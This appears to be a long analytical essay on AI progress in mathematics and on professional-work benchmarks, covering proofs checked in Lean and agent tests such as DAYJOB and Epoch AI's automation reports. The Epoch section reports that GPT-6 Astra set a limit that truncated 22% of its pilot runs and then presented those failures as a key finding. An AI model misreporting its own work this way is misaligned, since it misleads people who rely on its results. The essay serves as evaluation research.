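*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 12,500 high-school competition problems. Each has a short final answer that a program can compare with the key. One problem is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is seven, because he can choose two yellows or any of six pairs in different colours.

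The models of the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The team also gave 20 of the problems to each of six university students, who had an hour to solve them by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

Hendrycks and colleagues then estimated how large a model would have to be to score 40%. Their GPT-2 models improved from 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% with 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, gaining the remaining 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases, to roughly 10³⁵ parameters, the paper's estimate. The largest version of GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10¹¹. The team called scaling up this far impractical and concluded that large gains would require new algorithms.

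AI passed 40% about 15 months later, in June 2022, when Google's 540-billion-parameter Minerva scored 50%. Google had trained it further on mathematical text, had it write out many solutions to each problem, and used the most common answer. By 2024 OpenAI's o1 had reached 94.8%, according to Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*.

The 2021 estimate described what would happen if developers pre-trained larger models of the same kind and changed little else, and it may have been right about that. But Minerva also had better training data and used more computation on each problem, and o1 added reinforcement learning. In 2021, models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering than when they answered immediately, whereas o1 depends on long written reasoning.

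### Olympiad problems and FrontierMath

The MATH benchmark tests short answers, but mathematicians mostly write proofs. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems, each worth seven points, over two days. Each solution is a written proof several pages long, according to Scientific American.

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a score equivalent to a silver medal. But people had to translate the problems into a formal language by hand, and three of the solutions took three days in total, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six problems. A year later, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems, working in ordinary language and within the time limit.

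OpenAI's model scored 35 of 42 points on International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems without internet access or other tools. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), three former medallists graded its proofs, and the OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said the general-purpose model had received "very little IMO-specific work". If Tworek is right, most of its skill at writing proofs came from broader training. This suggests that skills can carry over, though perhaps only from one kind of mathematics to another.

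Epoch AI's FrontierMath again used answers that a program can check, but its questions were much harder. It has more than 350 problems, ranging from undergraduate level to early postdoctoral research. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest group, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In spring 2026 the best FrontierMath score was 50%, and Skuse wrote that the team expected saturation in the next year or two. But in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4 and solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

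People had already solved every problem in those tiers. First Proof, a challenge that 11 mathematicians set in early 2026, came closer to research. They posed ten questions from their own work and withheld the proofs, each about five pages or less, so the answers could not have been in any system's training data. The best systems, again from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, solved about half. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts, and that its process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

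*FrontierMath: Open Problems* posed 15 problems that no human had solved. By spring 2026, AI had solved one of them, from the least significant category.

### Open problems solved in 2026

AI's results became much more important in May. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Other arrangements have more, but Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. More precisely, it should eventually fall below *n*^(1 + ε) for every positive ε, however small.

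One of OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning models disproved this. It found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the conjectured limit by a polynomial factor, meaning the number of pairs grows at least as fast as *n*^(1 + δ) for some fixed positive δ. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI had recently been criticized for overstating GPT-5's role in solving other Erdős problems. This time, outside mathematicians had checked the proof.

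By July, the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. It states that if the formulas change volumes by the same factor everywhere, other polynomials can reverse them. The counterexample is a specific set of formulas, so anyone can verify it by calculation. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it was extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

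In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade, in fields ranging from sphere packing to cryptography. An internal version of its Astra model had produced them. Generating the text for all ten would have cost about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*.

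The next result settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agent started.

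How independently they did so is disputed. In a blog post, Willison (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had worked on the problem for almost a year, making extensive use of Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says it started after hearing rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts he had put into Codex, and says he got no answer. If it had, the 88-hour result would overstate what the model could do alone. Even if it had not, the rumours suggested that a problem of this kind could now be solved, which earlier mathematicians could not have known.

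OpenAI had begun training this model on 28 August. Less than a month later, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that the model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released a much larger collection of results in 722 manuscripts.

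On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how sharply waves can focus. The company's models had found the proof eight days earlier. The result also implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

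On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. The proofs concern two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the table has *a* and *b* in its top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, the permanent is still the determinant's formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computers can calculate the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of the table's size. The proofs show that no such method exists for the permanent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that AI wrote both proofs and that both come with versions a computer can check.

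### The Riemann hypothesis

Three days before those proofs appeared, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they become rarer among larger numbers. The number of primes below *x* is close to the integral of 1/ln *t* from 2 to *x*, which is about 37.6 billion for *x* = 10¹². If the hypothesis is true, this estimate is off by less than roughly √*x* ln *x*/(8π), or 1.1 million in this case. Mathematicians had already counted the primes below 10¹² and knew that the actual error was far smaller, but they had no guarantee that the bound held for every larger *x*.

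In 1859, Bernhard Riemann stated what is now called the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the primes, and holds that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line where the real part is ½ (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

An unreleased version of Claude had tried to solve the Riemann hypothesis that summer and failed, but it made progress on a related question during the attempt. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude raised the proportion of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros proven to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

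The successful attempt combined Claude's work with an expert's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes part of Alpöge's note on what each contributed. Alpöge had noticed that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to a comparable setting for the real problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", and singles out its suggestion of how long to make a chain of transformations central to the argument.

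Alpöge's timeline begins with one of the results OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. So an AI result from one company seems to have contributed to a proof at another within six weeks. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) writes that the announcement was a huge surprise even after the year's earlier results.

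### What Lean checks

Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. A comparatively small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier results. Anyone who leaves a step unproved has to mark it with the word "sorry", so readers can search the code for gaps. The Lean code for OpenAI's ten August results contained no such marks.

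A proof that passes the kernel may still prove the wrong thing. If a definition contains a slip, a theorem that looks like a famous conjecture may be a much easier statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore sets out four checks that volunteers completed within about a day:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already part of Mathlib, the community's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
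- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found an exact match.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it. For two of them there is also a mathematical guarantee, which assumes only set theory, that they reject every false proof.

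The communities declared full confidence in the result. Without Lean, someone would have had to read the argument, and that could have taken years.

### How the training and the search work

The process starts with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The program checks only the final answer, but training makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. The model also learns habits that help on unfamiliar problems, such as testing a special case or abandoning an approach that leads to a contradiction.

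These habits let the model make good use of long thinking times, because a model that cannot notice and repair its mistakes will build on its first error. The average result in OpenAI's October release took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Developers can also run many attempts. If each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of one in 1,000, the chance is 63% after 1,000 attempts and over 99% after 5,000.

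Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which ones worked. Suppose 10,000 attempts yield 10 correct proofs, and a reviewer wrongly accepts 1% of the incorrect ones. The reviewer will approve about 100 false proofs along with the 10 correct ones. Lean can filter out the false proofs with little human effort if a person or an AI system first translates the arguments into code.

Some systems use Lean while searching for a proof. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes one in which a language model proposes the steps of a proof and Lean checks each one. The system solved nine open problems posed by Erdős.

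Other systems have used Lean only after finding a proof. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents had already resolved the Navier–Stokes problem when GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting the proof into Lean. The local smoothing proof went into Lean the day after the models found it. Not all results depend on huge numbers of attempts. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a Scientific American report that almost all the October results came from a single agent with a single prompt.

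The models can therefore often judge for themselves whether an argument works. But they may have learned this from automatic checks during training, so this ability doesn't show how well the same methods would work in fields without such checks.

The gains since 2024 have come largely from scaling reinforcement learning and thinking time, and the 2021 extrapolation included neither. Pre-training still matters because it gives a model the knowledge of existing mathematics that it uses in new proofs.

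### How often AI succeeds

A list of solved problems is hard to interpret without the number of problems attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 groups, one for each result. That is a success rate of roughly 9%, but the share of problems solved outright is lower because some results are substantial progress rather than full solutions.

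No mathematician was known to have solved these problems, so a rate of 9% is more impressive than it would be on an exam. But an open problem is not necessarily a hard one. A list of 4,000 probably includes many that few people have seriously tried, and the rate depends heavily on how many there are.

An earlier experiment had a higher success rate but weaker results. In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them (34%) and matched it on another 36. Gómez-Serrano thinks an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

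Because of a sign error, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 October manuscripts (0.4%) the day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 325 of the manuscripts (45%) came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The other 400 or so depend on readers to find any errors, so the number of flawed manuscripts could be higher than three. OpenAI has said it will add more Lean code as it obtains it.

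The failures put an upper bound on what the model could do with that much computation, but such bounds have quickly gone out of date. In September OpenAI tried its model on every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to one. The model did not solve the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved about 11 weeks later.

### Solving and understanding

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because mathematicians want understanding and solving problems is only a proxy for it.

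*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages if written out for people. Alpöge had first said more than 250,000, which he later called a joke. He thinks most of the material is probably unnecessary. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but not yet which ideas make it true or where else those ideas might apply.

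In *Community and Company*, Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, including which steps are new and which are well known. She accuses OpenAI of ignoring this duty and, by publishing first, preventing the mathematicians who use its products from fulfilling it. OpenAI partly accepts the point. It described its late-October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

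Mathematicians valued understanding long before AI could supply proofs. William Thurston, also a Fields medallist, argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the purpose of their work is to advance human understanding of mathematics. Sceptics who now ask for understanding from AI are therefore not necessarily moving the goalposts. That charge is fairer against anyone who offered a new proof as the test and dropped it once AI passed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted by Mowshowitz, says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other challenge, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He adds that with earlier results one could still reasonably suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

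Researchers have barely tested whether choosing problems and building theories are harder for AI than proving theorems. People selected the 4,000 problems that OpenAI used, and Alpöge chose the direction that led to the Riemann proof. Burnham, who reviews every submission to *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, said on Epoch AI's podcast that AI systems are not very good at finding suitable problems for it. But that benchmark has unusual requirements, so this is weak evidence about choosing problems in general. Claude's summer attempt on the Riemann hypothesis is slight evidence in the other direction, because Claude was given an impossible assignment and got a useful result on a neighbouring question instead.

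Some parts of understanding would be fairly easy to test. A program can measure whether AI has shortened the 17 million lines, and number theorists can report whether an AI-written explanation lets them follow the argument. Judging whether a new theory or research question was worthwhile takes much longer, because the answer depends on what other mathematicians later do with it.

### What carried over

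The results refute the claim that AI trained by current methods cannot produce important new mathematics. They also refute the strongest form of premise 3, that progress on benchmark tasks never comes with progress on the hardest human work. AI learned to solve competition problems, then research-level questions with known answers, then open problems, all in less than six years.

It is less certain how much of this was carry-over. The 2025 olympiad model and the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture were both general-purpose systems, which suggests that broad training in reasoning helped with research. But developers may also have trained later models directly on research-level proofs. In that case, competition scores and research ability rose together because the same companies were working on both. Benchmark scores would still have been a useful sign of progress in mathematics,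 but not of when particular problems would be solved. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved around 2035.

The narrower version of premise 2, about work with vague goals and slow feedback, still stands. So does part of the list of abilities that such work supposedly requires, including judgement and monitoring one's own progress. A mathematician had argued that whoever proved the Riemann hypothesis would need nearly all the abilities on that list. The proof does not establish that Claude has them all, because Alpöge supplied some of the judgement. The results that came from a single prompt are better evidence of what AI can do alone, but people had still written down the exact question before the model began.

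## How AI does on tests built from professional work

The work of accountants, lawyers and designers often starts from a vague request and a folder of documents rather than a clearly stated problem, and no program can check the result the way Lean checks a proof. Since 2025 several organisations have turned such work into tests. The best AI systems still fail more assignments than they pass on most of these tests, though scores have risen quickly.

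### The tests and their scores

According to *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average, to write the benchmark's tasks. The AI gets a detailed brief and must produce finished work, such as a report or spreadsheet. Experts then compare it with a professional's version without knowing which is which. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional on just under half of the tasks. In Mercor's later comparison, newer models scored up to 86% on these tasks.

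The best success rate on the Remote Labor Index, the set of freelance projects, has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, which Fable 5 achieved. The Center for AI Safety tested two other new models at the same time. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, both better than every earlier system.

Mercor's APEX-Agents test has 480 banking, consulting and legal tasks. According to *ShellBench* (2026), a paper on AI agents for personal tasks, the agent searches a simulated workplace full of files, and an AI judge marks the result against a rubric listing what good work must contain. When Mercor released the test in January 2026, the best model completed 24% of the tasks in a single attempt. APEX-Agents also reports how often an agent succeeds on all eight of its attempts at a task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would do so only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

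*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led from the University of California, Berkeley, covers many more fields, 55 in all. More than 250 experts helped build the tasks by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. The agent gets a description, the input files and a virtual computer with the relevant software. Programs mark most of the results. For example, a cutting path for a machine tool scores zero if the tool would hit something, and otherwise earns marks for accuracy.

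The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, got full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. It solved 38.1% of the tasks in the easiest of three tiers and none in the hardest, where no agent solved more than one task in 38. The same agent had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work.

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, built a benchmark of realistic legal assignments. *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026 and that GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. The two figures come from separate leaderboards, one of them for version 1 of the test, so changes to the test may account for part of the rise.

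The best score on FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's programming test, rose from 45.5% at launch to 49.1% in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond in June, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), but that test predates version 2.0 and the scores are not comparable.

The DAYJOB tests come from Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers. In *DAYJOB*, Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) introduced 130 tasks built by healthcare and finance professionals. They estimate that a professional would need an average of 13.6 hours for a healthcare task and 16.6 hours for a finance task. The requests resemble those a colleague might send. The shortest healthcare request is only for a short write-up of a case for a morbidity and mortality meeting, where hospital staff review deaths and complications. The agent has to work out the rest from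 the files.

An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, opens the finished files and checks them against a rubric that typically has about 50 criteria. An attempt passes only if it meets every one. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rates, 24.7% in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. The median pass rates for the 30 systems tested were 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB: Tax* (2026) followed in October with 50 assignments from tax practice. They come with 1,789 files in all, including a photograph of a handwritten receipt and a log showing that a company's crews had worked in five states, although the client assumed it operated in one. An attempt passes if it meets 95% of an assignment's criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time.

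### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI began with an informal experiment in *How close is AI to taking my job*. The researcher Anson Ho proposed trying AI on tasks that people regularly do at work, then repeating the exercise to see how fast AI improves. He tried this on his own job in February 2026. AI failed every task, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

In October Epoch AI published a larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the set-up in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

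Epoch AI's staff judged the results by the standard they expect of each other. Each task has a rubric of things an employee's work would have to get right, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI. This employee standard differs from GDPval's because an AI's work can be better than a rival piece of work and still contain a mistake that someone has to fix.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%, but neither met the standard on any task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier items and missed the harder ones. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

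For example, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models in a pilot experiment, and it set the limit on how much text they could produce so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Setting the limit on a model's runs too low can distort every later conclusion. If a model correctly answers 80% of the questions it finishes, but the limit cuts off 22% of its runs at random and leaves those answers blank, its measured accuracy drops to about 62%. A researcher who looked at the blank answers would raise the limit and run the experiment again.

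The leading models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Models with downloadable weights struggled even with these tasks. In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow but still crammed too much information into its chart. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. AI met the standard on none of the 11 remaining tasks, but because an easier task was left out, this result slightly understates what AI could do at Epoch AI.

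The November rerun included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again no model met the employee standard. One month is too short to judge the rate of progress, and models can improve a good deal without meeting a standard that requires everything to be right.

The test's standard may also be stricter than an office's. Hong and colleagues say a manager would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it, but managers revise human drafts too. The fairest comparison would be with a new employee's first draft.

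### A missed tax deadline

One of Surge AI's tax clients, Anna, moved out of her condo in August 2024. She wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale.

Suppose Anna had lived in the condo for many years. If she sells in October 2026, the five-year period starts in October 2021, and she lived there for nearly three of those years. If she sells in January 2027, the total is still more than two and a half years. An AI agent correctly told her that both dates met the requirement.

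But the five-year window moves forward as Anna waits, and each month removes a month of residence from its beginning. At the end of August 2027, she will have exactly two years of residence left in it. If a buyer withdraws and the sale slips past that deadline, which the agent did not mention, she could lose the exclusion. On a profit of $250,000 taxed at 15%, that would cost her $37,500.

OpenAI's Astra did not find the deadline in any of its five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus found it in all five. A model with an even chance of finding it would miss it five times in a row only about 3% of the time, so bad luck probably doesn't explain Astra's result. Astra applied the rule to both dates but apparently did not check what else the rule meant for someone in Anna's position.

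Finley and colleagues describe a similar failure in finance. A fund administrator asks whether anything should stop a new client's first reports from going out that day. Someone has entered a share price quoted in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth 100 times as much, or $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol did not report this error. It recommended holding the reports because of two smaller pricing errors, with a net effect of $132,000, and stated that it had found no other reason to hold them.

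In a healthcare task, a clinician asks for a review of laboratory results before discharging a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually harmless facial weakness. The patient also has neck pain and slightly slurred speech, which could be signs of a torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included the possibility of such a cause but continued, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary." Its answer was that discharge was reasonable. A Grok model given the same record recommended emergency evaluation.

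These agents answered the request as written when the important problem lay outside it. Few exam questions test for this, because exam writers normally make sure their questions ask about what matters. Other current models caught both the deadline and the possible torn artery, so these cases are better evidence that AI is unreliable at noticing such problems than that it can't notice them at all.

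### Whether more self-contained tasks get higher scores

If vague goals and missing context are what make professional work hard for AI, systems should score highest on the tests with the most self-contained tasks. The table lists seven tests roughly from most to least self-contained, an order based on judgement. The scores are the best reported above, except for ORGWorld's.

| Test | What the AI has to work out for itself | What counts as success | Best score |
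|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Little: the brief is detailed | Work as good as a professional's | 86% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Little about the goal, more about the method | Full marks | 24.0% |
| Remote Labor Index | Little about the goal, more about the method | Work as good as a professional's | 15.8% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Some unstated requirements | Meeting maintainers' criteria | 49.1% |
| DAYJOB, healthcare and finance | Which files matter and whether the request makes sense | Meeting every criterion | 24.7% and 23.9% |
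| DAYJOB: Tax | The same, plus problems the client has not raised | Meeting 95% of criteria | 10.8% |
| ORGWorld | How to handle duties that change during the day | Completing a workday | 69.6% |

The scores do not follow this order. ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays in which an agent must keep up with changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of them. Thirteen of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%, so scores depend on more than the type of task.

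*Agents' Last Exam* sets tasks with clear goals and results that programs can mostly check, but the best agent still failed three-quarters of them. When Sun and colleagues classified the failures of one agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach. They attributed this mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge, which a task can require even when its goal is clear to a professional. About a third of the public tasks call mainly for software with a graphical interface, but agents often avoided it and improvised with scripts.

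GDPval and DAYJOB are easier to compare because Finley and colleagues counted the same features in both.

| Average per task | GDPval | DAYJOB, healthcare | DAYJOB, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the request | 337 | 49 | 81 |
| Input files | 1.2 | 19.8 | 25.7 |
| Hours for a professional | 6.7 | 13.6 | 16.6 |

The DAYJOB requests are shorter and leave the agent to search many more files, some of them irrelevant or out of date. This could explain the much lower scores, but the tasks also take a professional more than twice as long, and the passing rule is far stricter. A system with a 97% chance of meeting each of 50 criteria, independently of the others, would meet all 50 only 22% of the time (0.97⁵⁰).

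In DAYJOB's results, Opus 5.5 passes 24.7% of healthcare attempts under the strict rule, which requires meeting every criterion, and 62.4% if an attempt needs to meet only 90% of them. So more than a third of its attempts fail by missing a tenth of the criteria or less. But those attempts may still not be good enough. In the fund task, an agent could find the $26 million error, give the wrong advice about when to release the reports, and still meet 95% of the criteria.

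Experiments that change only the amount of guidance give clearer evidence. Finley and colleagues cite one from the GDPval paper, in which GPT-5 did worse when its prompts left out where to find the data and how to approach the problem. The tasks required the same knowledge and only the instructions changed, so this is close to the comparison critics need to defend premise 2. But the experiment involved one model from 2025, and people might also do worse with less guidance. To show that vagueness is a special weakness of AI, researchers would have to give professionals both versions of the tasks and find that their work suffers less than AI's does.

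Even DAYJOB is more self-contained than a real job. Reviewers checked that every task could be solved with the files supplied, but an employee may need a fact that nobody has written down.

### Weaknesses of the tests

Many of the tests are small. On the 50 tax assignments, the top three models scored 10.8%, 9.6% and 9.2%. If repeated attempts at the same assignment usually end the same way, the standard error of the top score is about 4 points, so the differences among the three could easily be due to chance. Scores on Epoch AI's 11 tasks are even less certain. A system that would meet the employee standard on 24% of such tasks has about a 5% chance of meeting it on none of the 11.

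A model's average score also depends on which fields a benchmark covers, so two benchmarks can give the same model quite different averages without either being wrong. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 earned more than half of the marks in computational mathematics and less than a quarter in education. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026) criticise GDPval and *Agents' Last Exam* for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a list of occupations. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design.

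A grader who knows that AI produced a piece of work may be harsher or more lenient than usual. GDPval avoids this by hiding the source. Ho could not hide it, because he gave the AI its tasks himself. DAYJOB's judge is an Anthropic model, and Anthropic models lead the benchmark's rankings. AI graders' bias towards their own work might extend to work by other models from the same developer. However, this judge has less discretion than most, because it must cite evidence for each verdict and many criteria specify an exact figure.

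Epoch AI and Surge AI also withhold help that workers normally have. DAYJOB's instructions tell the agent not to ask for clarification, and Epoch AI gave no feedback on a first draft. An AI that can ask questions and revise its work might do much better, although someone would have to spend time answering. The missing help does not explain every failure. A quick question would have settled whether the share price was in cents or rand, but the agent first had to suspect a problem.

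Most of the authors have a commercial interest. Surge AI and Mercor benefit when tests reveal weaknesses that more training might fix. Harvey and Cognition sell agents for the kind of work they test. Surge AI probably chose striking examples to publish. Outsiders can check its healthcare and finance results because it released 100 of the 130 tasks along with the testing software, but those tasks can now end up in training data. To avoid this, Sun and colleagues have published only about a tenth of their tasks.

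### Level and rate of progress

The results mostly support the critics' claim that AI is weak at the hardest tasks. The best systems cannot yet take on varied professional assignments and deliver work that nobody needs to check. They fail most Remote Labor Index projects and most DAYJOB tasks, and Epoch AI would not have accepted any of the work in its October test as it stood. GDPval shows that AI can match professionals when the brief is detailed and the graders compare finished products. None of these tests covers work that takes a professional many months, such as building up a department, so they provide little direct evidence about the very hardest work.

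The evidence suggests that AI is improving at such tasks, contrary to the rate claim. DAYJOB provides the cleanest comparison because Finley and colleagues gave older and newer models the same tasks, software and judge. The table shows pairs of successive models run at the same reasoning setting.

| Older and newer model | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | 8.4% → 24.7% | 11.3% → 23.9% |
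| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | 5.6% → 9.6% | 9.0% → 19.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | 1.6% → 3.6% | 5.5% → 9.3% |
| Grok 4.6 and 4.7 | 2.8% → 8.4% | 12.8% → 14.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash | 0.0% → 0.8% | 2.8% → 2.8% |

Some of these gains could be due to chance, but none of the scores fell, and the leading model line's pass rate at least doubled in both fields. Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June 2026, and Finley and colleagues' results date from September. The sixfold rise on the Remote Labor Index took less than a year, though better software around the models contributed.

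Todd argues that people who expect AI to stall outside mathematics and programming mistake weaker performance for slower improvement. DAYJOB's results support that distinction for assignments that take a professional a day or two, but do not show why the models improved. Developers may have trained them on similar assignments, in which case the gains may not extend to professions for which nobody has built such training assignments.

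## Whether AI lags on tasks that cannot be checked automatically

Critics who accept that AI is improving at some professional work can still defend a narrower version of premise 3. They argue that AI improves quickly at verifiable tasks, such as writing a proof in Lean, where someone can check the result quickly and accurately, usually with a program. They say it improves slowly at judgement-heavy tasks, such as planning a new line of research, where only experts can grade the result. If they are right, progress on most benchmarks is a poor guide to AI's progress on much of the work people do.

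### How training rewards a proof and a research plan

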